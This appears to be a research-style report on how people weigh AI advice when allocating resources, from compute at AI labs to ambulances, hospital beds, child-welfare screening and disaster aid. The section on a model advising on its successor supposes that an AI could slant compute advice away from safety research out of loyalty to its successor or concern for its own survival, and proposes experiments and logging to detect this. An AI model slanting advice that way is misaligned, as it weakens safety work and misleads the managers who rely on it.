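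Agents also use computing power while they do other work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. If a researcher asks an agent to diagnose a failed training run, the agent may choose which tests to run and in what order. Each choice is small, and nobody at the company is likely to think of it as allocation. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

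A company's leaders may have only loose control over where its processors go. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so the other models must already have had about three times as much capacity as the Astra-class models, and the total must have fallen by only about 2 per cent. The leadership restricted the Astra work, but researchers seem to have decided how to use the freed processors. OpenAI gives no figures on whether those researchers asked an AI for suggestions.

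Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that share is 26 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Leading a task in this sense does not give Claude authority over computing power. If a manager gives Claude 500 processors to find the best settings for a training run, Claude leads the task, but the manager chose the task and how many processors to allocate to it.

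Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate and an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on processors. The figure does not show who proposed this division or whether anyone considered another.

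The closest evidence concerns advice on what to do next in a research project. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports on 129 moments at which researchers had taken a detour. The model suggested a better next step in 64 per cent of them. The test covered only moments at which the person had gone wrong, so it doesn't show whether always following the model would improve decisions overall. For example, a researcher who chooses the right next step 80 times out of 100 would correct about 13 of her 20 mistakes by always following the model. But if the model also gave bad advice on a fifth of the other 80 choices, she would spoil 16 good decisions and end up worse off.

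METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had some access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. One of Anthropic's founders wrote that METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

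None of these company measurements tests whether managers defer to AI when they divide computing power.

### When a model advises on its successor

Suppose Anthropic's managers asked Claude how to divide next quarter's processors between training the next Claude and research that might find faults in it. Claude could have a conflict of interest, because its advice would affect the resources of a system much like itself and the chance that people would restrict that system. This risk is hypothetical, and the companies' figures contain no evidence that a model has slanted its advice in this way.

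Even a small slant in the model's advice would matter. If safety work has 6 per cent of the processors and the model recommends 4 per cent, safety research loses a third of its capacity, while everything else grows by only about 2 per cent. A manager who looks mainly at the training budget would hardly notice the change.

A model might not favour its successor. The successor will probably replace it, so a model that cared about its own survival might instead advise against training one. Current models may have no stable preference either way. Human managers also have a conflict of interest, since many own shares in the company, but their colleagues know this and can allow for it.

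However, the advice could have the same bias without any loyalty. Training raises benchmark scores, whereas a month of safety research may show only that nobody found a fault. Advice based on measurable progress per processor-hour will tend to favor more training, regardless of whose model gives it.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the model the same budget figures many times, describing the new system as the model's own successor in half of the requests and as another company's system in the other half. Higher recommendations for its own successor would suggest favouritism. Equally high recommendations for both would suggest that the cause is how the model measures progress.

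Better records would also help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every use of their processors and publish how they divide them, so that a slowdown can be verified. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of the scheme would not hold up against a company determined to cheat. The log would record where the processor-hours went. If companies also kept the AI's recommendation and the manager's own first proposal, an auditor could see how often the advice changed the split.

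## Does AI advice help people allocate ambulances, hospital beds and disaster aid?

A dispatcher on an emergency call has only a minute or two to question a recommendation, while a loan officer can phone the applicant the next day. The dispatcher's only evidence may be what a frightened relative says about a patient she can't see. Sending an ambulance that isn't needed also does far less harm than missing an emergency.

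When one kind of error is much more harmful than another, a more accurate system can do more harm overall. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies. In one of them, a model judged urgency correctly in 60.8 per cent of cases, against 47.6 per cent for call-centre specialists. The model overrated the urgency of 31.1 per cent of cases, against 45.7 per cent for the specialists, but underrated 8.1 per cent, against 6.7. Per 100 cases, that is about fifteen fewer overrated and one or two more underrated, so the model does less harm than the specialists only if underrating a case is less than about ten times as harmful as overrating one.

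Most of this research tests models on old records. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials of AI advice in live dispatching, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden, and had doubts about the quality of both.

### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise more of these cases. A model analysed the audio of emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to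 send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

From September 2018 to December 2019, the software randomly showed some alerts and hid others. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to find out which patients had suffered an arrest.

| Arrests counted | Who or what had to recognise them | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,110 in the calls the model processed | Model | 85.0% |
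| All 1,110 in the calls the model processed | Dispatchers | 77.5% |
| 336 that the model flagged, with the alert hidden | Dispatchers | 90.5% |
| 318 that the model flagged, with the alert shown | Dispatchers | 93.1% |

The model recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts made no significant difference. Dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, with or without an alert. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 per cent of calls with an alert and 61.9 per cent of those without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

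### Why a good detector changed so little

When the alerts were hidden, dispatchers still recognised 90.5 per cent of the cardiac arrests the model flagged, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the size of their trial to detect a difference of 10 points. A rough calculation from their counts puts the effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

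The alerts saved little time, even though the model flagged an arrest on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised it. Dispatchers who saw the alert took 20 seconds to reach the same conclusion, and those who didn't see it took 22. Those who saw it seem to have kept listening until they were convinced.

Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. In the group that saw them, more than four in five were false (2,122 of 2,581). *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher had no quick way to tell a true alert from a false one.

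Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulance runs for each extra arrest recognised. Recognising an arrest doesn't always save a life, though many people would accept 28 extra runs if it did. Dispatchers often gave no instructions for chest compressions even when they recognised an arrest, and some patients would have died whatever anyone did. The extra runs are also harder to justify when crews are scarce.

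Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more. More training might have helped dispatchers catch some of the 54 missed cardiac arrests. But reducing the model's false alerts would probably help more, because dispatchers would have a better reason to comply. The researchers also recommend this.

The trial can't show whether dispatchers who saw a false alert sent more needless ambulances (a commission error) than those who didn't, because its main comparison left out every false alert.

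Lee and colleagues describe a later study of the model's errors, which found that it often missed cardiac arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. The same calls would mislead many dispatchers, which also limits what the model could add.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a tool that helped Swedish dispatchers choose between patients whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance, but not urgently. When several of these patients were waiting and an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected their names and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed the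 patients with the nurses who had taken the calls and decided whom to help first.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, turned out to be the worst when a crew measured them. Ties counted as correct too. Over 1,245 decisions, the results were as follows:

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct decisions |
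|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool (estimated afterwards) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 80.9 per cent of the time, while those who couldn't see it still chose the same patient 54 per cent of the time. The advice therefore changed only about 27 choices in every 100. A bank's ordinary records don't allow this comparison, but the trial did because its software calculated a recommendation in every case and hid about half of them.

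The dispatchers overrode the tool in 19 per cent of cases. Always following it would have raised their accuracy from 68.3 to 72.2 per cent, so their overrides introduced about four more errors per 100 decisions than they corrected.

The dispatchers might have done better by considering the tool's confidence. The screen marked a recommendation red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was lower. The red recommendations were correct 78.5 per cent of the time and the orange ones 67.4 per cent, but dispatchers followed both about equally often. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if the dispatchers had followed every red recommendation and kept their own decisions on the orange ones, they would have been right 71.8 per cent of the time, so nearly all the harm came from overriding red recommendations.

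Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to exclude cases in which the decision should depend on something other than the patient's medical condition, such as the distance to the ambulance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold. These are the cases in which a person is most likely to know something the model doesn't. The trial therefore measured how well dispatchers overrode the tool after excluding most of the cases in which they had the best reasons to do so, and it doesn't show that their knowledge was useless.

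Vital signs are also an imperfect measure of need. A patient with a broken hip may be in agony but have a normal pulse and temperature. If a nurse persuaded the dispatcher to send that patient the first ambulance, her good judgement could count as a mistake in the trial.

The dispatchers also did not become more deferential over time. During the trial, which ran for nearly four years, the odds that they would follow the tool fell slightly each month, though the change was not statistically significant. In Spatola's experiments, by contrast, people relied on an AI more over time. One difference is that the Swedish dispatchers had to discuss each choice with the nurses, which may have kept them thinking about it.

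The main result barely reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can make it non-significant. They stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. They also excluded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher made another comparison with the same patients before any ambulance left. Of these, 200 had started in the group without advice, and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers tried again hoping to get a recommendation. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias but had only "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

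If the Swedish tool did help, the reason may be when it gave advice and what following that advice required. The Copenhagen alert was usually false, and it interrupted dispatchers who were already listening for a cardiac arrest. Acting on it meant committing an extra ambulance and a doctor. Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose which patient would get an ambulance. One patient would get it either way, so following the tool didn't use any more crews. Dispatchers with the recommendation also took less time from the comparison to sending the ambulance, a median of 96 seconds against 202 without it, though the researchers had not planned to measure this.

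A language model could make similar comparisons without years of local training data. Lee and colleagues describe a study of written scenarios in which GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with paramedics on the most urgent request 76.5 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 93.8 per cent when the paramedics were unanimous, but dispatchers need the least help with those cases.

### Triage nurses and hospital beds

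At the hospital, a triage nurse gives each patient an urgency level from 1 (the most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) examined the financial effects of a tool that recommends a level and shows the reasons for it. Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023. Nurses could choose a different level from the one it recommended.

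Nurses placed 35.4 per cent of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9 per cent. These patients could use faster treatment areas, some of which don't need beds. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute most of the fall to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6 per cent more visits without more staff or space.

This is a large change in how nurses sorted patients, but we can't tell from it how often they overrode the tool or whether they were right to. A shorter queue is good for patients only if those the nurses moved to a lower level could safely wait or receive simpler care. The study compared departments before and after they began using the tool, but had no comparison group of similar departments without it. Some of the study's authors work for the company that sells the tool.

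The financial results give hospitals a reason to want nurses to agree with such a tool. Revenue rose by $15.4 million over six months. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a hospital's costs stay the same when it sees more patients, but only $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. A manager who believes the higher estimate may be less patient with a nurse who often moves patients back to the slower queue.

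Hong, Crowder and colleagues write in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* that the effect of these tools on patients' outcomes is still poorly defined.

Hospitals can also use predictions of admissions to prepare beds earlier. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, triage nurses at six hospitals predicted whether each adult patient would need admission. According to the medical information service epocrates, the nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and a model 85.4 per cent. The nurses identified 64.8 per cent of the patients who were later admitted, and the model 70.8 per cent. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the model's performance.

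The nurses seem to have known little at triage that wasn't already in the data, at least when they could answer only yes or no. That is a good argument for letting software estimate how many beds a ward will need tonight. The finding is much less useful for deciding who should get the last bed, because the model predicted whether doctors would admit a patient, and two patients who would both be admitted may not need the bed equally.

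### A robot in a fire and a faulty score

Two older studies seem to conflict on whether people notice that a system has gone wrong. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided participants in an ordinary task, and guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

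The emergency seems to have made people more willing to follow the robot. They followed it in the smoke even though they had evidently noticed its failures. Computerworld (2016) reports that in other experiments, which did not involve an emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's earlier contact with child services. The tool labelled the cases with the highest risk that a child would be removed from home as "mandatory" investigations, but a call worker could still close such a case with a supervisor's approval.

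The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong data, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. Most of the resulting errors in the scores were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The researchers recalculated the scores so they could compare the correct ones with those the workers saw.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with about a third of all labels, so they had some ability to pick out the errors, but not much.

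The call workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases. The call workers had apparently found children at risk whom the tool had underrated.

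Scores that were too high made less difference to workers' decisions, except in the highest range. One possible reason is that a worker who misses a child in danger may have to live with a death, while a needless investigation distresses the family but seldom makes the news. The county still couldn't investigate every case, and it investigated about 45 per cent of them both before and after it introduced the tool.

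### What the screeners had

The call workers could check the evidence themselves, because they had heard the call and could open the same county records that the tool was supposed to use. Where the fault had turned a family's history into a zero, the records still contained that history. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score.

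De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both helped, but they could not test this because they were analysing past decisions. They also say that people hired after the tool arrived might do worse. This is Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, except that the new workers would never have had the skill.

The workers may not have noticed any errors in the scores. They would have produced the same pattern by giving a lot of weight to the call and the records and little to the score. The outcome for the children is the same either way. But a county that wanted to keep this protection would need to preserve the workers' access to the evidence and their time to read it. Warning them that the software can be wrong would not be a substitute.

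The people in the smoke had some evidence too, since they had seen the robot fail and knew the way they had come in. But they had no time to think and had never practiced leaving that building in a fire. They may also have assumed that someone had designed the robot for emergencies, even if it was bad at guiding visitors at other times. If some of them guessed that the researchers would not really put them in danger, following the robot would have seemed harmless to them.

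An emergency dispatcher is somewhere between the two. She is trained and can gather her own evidence by questioning the caller, but she may have less than two minutes to use it. Dispatchers in Copenhagen tended to rely on their own judgement rather than blindly obey the machine, and they missed cardiac arrests as a result. Urgency alone doesn't make people defer to a machine, and whether they have their own way of doing the task seems to matter more.

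### How a forecast can become a quota

Even a well-informed professional may follow the software if her manager judges her by whether she does. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, has been accused of judging staff this way with nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance programme for older Americans.

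InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT. STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the number of days the algorithm projected.

If that report is right, the target left almost no room for judgement. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. An employee who thought a patient needed one more day could grant it within the target only if the projection was at least 100 days. If the target applied to the average of all her patients, she could extend one stay only by shortening others. In either case, she would still sign each decision and could cite her right to depart from the tool.

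Such a target would also make the tool look accurate. If staff ended coverage on the projected day, many patients would go home that day, and their records would match the projection. An engineer who used those records to update the model would be training it on the results of its own advice.

Allegheny County also put pressure on its staff to follow the software by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory label. Workers still closed about a third of those cases. A supervisor can agree to an exception after hearing the reason for it, unlike a numerical target, which counts every departure against the employee regardless of the reason.

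The company disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

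That lawsuit began in 2023. The plaintiffs, who include the families of patients who died, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that their insurance should have covered. According to the Becker's article *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims in February 2025 but let two continue, one for breach of contract and the other for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

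Much of the dispute since then has been about evidence. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a "putative" class action, which means the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

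The documents could establish whether the 1 per cent target existed and what happened to employees who missed it. Finding out whether the target changed decisions would also require data on how long staff let similar patients stay when no target applied.

### A drought that the model missed

Some disaster aid organisations release money automatically when a model's forecast or estimate passes an agreed level. This avoids weeks of argument about whether a crisis is bad enough. But a wrong estimate can hold back money that people need.

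In 2016, a severe drought left about 6.5 million people in Malawi short of food. The government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The agency used a computer model, based on satellite rainfall data, to estimate how many people a drought would affect. It was a conventional crop model, not machine learning, and its estimate was around 21,000, far too few to trigger a payment.

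Malawian officials could see that the harvest had failed, but they had no power to override the trigger. They disputed the result, and the agency found that many farmers had switched to a type of maize that ripens faster than the one in the model, so the dry weeks had come at a worse time for their crop than the model assumed. Once the model used the right maize, the policy paid Malawi about $8 million in early 2017, many months after the government had declared a disaster.

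Like the call workers in Allegheny County, the Malawian officials had the advantage of evidence that did not depend on the model. The call workers could act on theirs the same day, with a supervisor's approval at most, while the officials had to get the model changed first.

An insurer has good reason not to let a government it covers override the trigger, since any government would be tempted to claim that its drought was worse than the model showed. An aid agency dividing its own money between districts doesn't have that problem to the same degree. It could let the trigger release money automatically and also let officials release some without it if they have evidence, such as a survey of failed crops. Officials could then respond quickly to a disaster the model missed, while anyone who wanted to stop a triggered payment would need a stronger case. This makes sense because missing a disaster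 does more harm than paying unnecessarily, provided the agency keeps enough money in reserve for the next district.

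## Which procedures make people check AI advice better?

To improve on an AI's recommendations, a loan officer needs help telling the good ones from the bad. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that show people how reliable the AI is.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In the simplest procedure, the officer writes down his own decision before the software shows its recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such steps to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis.

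Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs for AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of the forcing designs, in which they either chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

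When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for those with a forcing design. Those who saw the advice immediately found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of these meals, and those with a forcing design found it in 27 per cent. People without any AI found it in 49 per cent, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

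Accuracy over all the meals barely changed, at 57 per cent with forcing and 56 without. Since forcing added 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, it must have cost about 5 points on the rest. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 per cent of the time. A bank whose software is right nine times in ten would lose between 2 and 3 points, though it might accept that if the errors its officers caught were the expensive ones. (These are rough figures from rounded averages.)

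The experiment doesn't show how well deciding first works by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results from the three designs and found no significant differences between them. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

People who commit to an answer may also cling to it, as the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies did. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. They knew the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy only from 37 to 50 per cent.

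### Explanations that make checking easier

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and others in which explanations made people accept an AI's advice more often, whether or not it was right. An officer who can see the software's reasons might still notice a bad one, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. In the visual puzzles, an explanation shown after the AI's answer made participants more confident but no more accurate.

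Explanations seem to help when reading them takes less work than solving the problem again. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and reports that explanations that are easy to understand reduce over-reliance. It also reports that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For the bakery, "takings fell in November, see page 3 of the statements" would probably be more useful than a fluent paragraph about risk, because the officer can check the claim on page 3.

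Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six questions in ten. The expert explanations came from Bansal's earlier work.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
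| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, which few measures do, and only the people who read them scored higher than the AI's own 60 per cent. On visual puzzles, people who read such explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the wrong answers, and no kind of support did significantly better than showing the answer alone. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument line by line, but have to check a description of a pattern against the picture.

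The groups were small. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for errors corrected, so one set may be a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

### Stated uncertainty

Software can also show a confidence score with its advice, so that the officer spends his time on doubtful files. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people estimating house values match their trust to a model's reliability.

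Matching people's trust more closely to the AI's reliability doesn't always improve their decisions, however. Stated probabilities did not help with the LSAT questions. In the meal experiment, a message that appeared when the AI's confidence was low made no significant difference. The Swedish dispatchers followed less confident recommendations about as often as confident ones.

The numbers may still contain information that people fail to use. In the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities were right 60.5 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that a fixed rule applied to the same answers would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the person's. But under such a rule, the person no longer decides the cases in which the AI is confident.

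### Sending people the hard cases

Engineers have developed this idea into "learning to defer", in which a system decides most cases itself and passes the rest to a person. The simplest version passes on a case when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Other versions also predict how likely the person is to be wrong and compare that with the model's confidence. Managers choose what share of cases the system keeps. If it keeps 90 per cent of 500 cases, a person sees the other 50.

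With this method, the software no longer only gives advice on the cases it keeps. A bank could still use it to choose which files get a long review, while requiring an officer to sign every file.

Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 loans, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 files it is least sure about. An officer who rejects half of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the right ones would lower accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent if he reviewed every file, as the review formula showed. If he reviews only the 200 uncertain files, he corrects 30 errors and spoils 14 good recommendations, so accuracy rises to 91.6 per cent. He does better with the same skill because the software is right on only 70 per cent of the files he reviews. However, the 40 errors among the files the software is more sure about go through without a real check.

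That calculation assumes the officer judges each file as well as before. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the selection of cases changes a person's judgement. It first showed that learning to defer can produce a very uneven selection. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the software kept about 90 per cent of all cases, the three methods tested passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of that class.

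They then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly identified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the proportion of smooth galaxies affected which kind people got wrong.

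Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt an answer after giving it several times in a row, rather than missing the rare kind as airport screeners do with dangerous objects. In the uneven groups, the longer participants had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants received no feedback that might have corrected their expectations.

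If the same thing happens at a bank, a loan officer who receives only doubtful files, and should refuse most of them, may start approving bad loans because so many refusals in a row feel wrong. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of good and bad cases may be uneven, which takes almost no effort. The bank could also add ordinary files to his pile, but he would then spend part of his day on cases that didn't need his review.

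### Warnings on uncertain predictions

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions when a person makes every decision. In "selective abstention", the software hides the prediction and the person decides alone. In "selective friction", the software shows the prediction with a yellow flag to make the person look more carefully.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the predicted chance that a borrower will repay, then

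*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty score is 0 when the model predicts a chance of 0 or 100 per cent, and 1 when it predicts 50 per cent. If the bank sets the limit at 0.8, the software flags every prediction between about 24 and 76 per cent.

The measure works badly for the bakery. The model gives the owner a 9 per cent chance of not repaying, and the entropy of about 0.44 is too low to trigger a flag. Yet she is only two percentage points over the bank's 7 per cent limit, so a small correction could change the recommendation. A bank whose limit is far from 50 per cent should flag predictions close to that limit.

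Some groups may also be flagged more often than others, because predictions tend to be less certain for people who are poorly represented in past lending data. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about an applicant who is predicted to repay, but with some uncertainty. The loan officer doubts the prediction because of the flag and refuses her out of prejudice. His override then adds discrimination that following the model's recommendation would have avoided.

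A loan officer could also approve an applicant whom the model underrates for lack of data. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often, and cite Angelova and colleagues' finding that most overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Sargeant and colleagues present the finding as evidence about lenders, but it comes from a study of judges, so it bears less directly on loans.

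They still prefer friction to abstention, partly for legal reasons and partly because an uncertain prediction can contain useful information. They offer no experiment, but a bank could run one by flagging a random half of its uncertain files and comparing how often officers refuse applicants from each group with and without the flag.

### A second adviser

A second opinion is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two systems each judge 90 of 100 loans correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about one loan and disagree on about 18. A loan officer who reviews only the disagreements will see about nine of the first system's ten errors. If the second system makes six of the same errors as the first, they will disagree on only eight loans, and the officer will see only four of the first system's errors. Agreement between two similar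 models can therefore be falsely reassuring.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 online participants to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants answered before seeing advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain.

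When the advisers mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. A bank might therefore gain more from one adviser that sometimes dissents than from several that usually agree. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite evidence that averaging conflicting opinions or taking a majority vote usually works better than letting people choose among them.

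A colleague who hasn't seen the software's score may be more independent than a second model trained on similar data. Using a colleague also costs more, because the bank has to pay for a second reading of every file.

### Planting errors to see who notices

An employer can plant mistakes to measure how often its staff notice them. Suppose a supervisor takes 20 old files whose correct answer is clear, changes the software's recommendation on each to the wrong one, mixes them into an officer's ordinary work and stops his decisions on them from taking effect. If he catches 12, his detection rate is 60 per cent, although with so few files his true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent. The supervisor also has to count how often he rejects correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 mistakes.

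Planted errors should be as hard to catch as real ones. People in the emissions experiment caught most simple slips but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so a test that used only swapped digits would overstate how well they catch errors.

The test errors should also be about as rare as real ones. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies in which people missed more targets when targets made up no more than a tenth of the images. They found the opposite pattern in their galaxy experiment, so it is hard to predict how rarity will affect an officer who sorts files. Telling staff that tests occur may usefully keep them alert, but it makes the results a poor guide to their work when testing stops.

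Holding staff accountable can also help, depending on what they are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues report that people in work by Skitka's group made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Making them accountable for a separate tracking task did not help.

### What deference does to judgement

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to AI advice does harm beyond the errors it causes. They focus mainly on people who see evidence against the advice and follow it anyway. In their example, a radiologist sees that a growth in a patient's lung has irregular edges. She knows that he smoked and believes both facts call for more tests, but she goes against her own judgement and discharges him because the software labels the growth benign.

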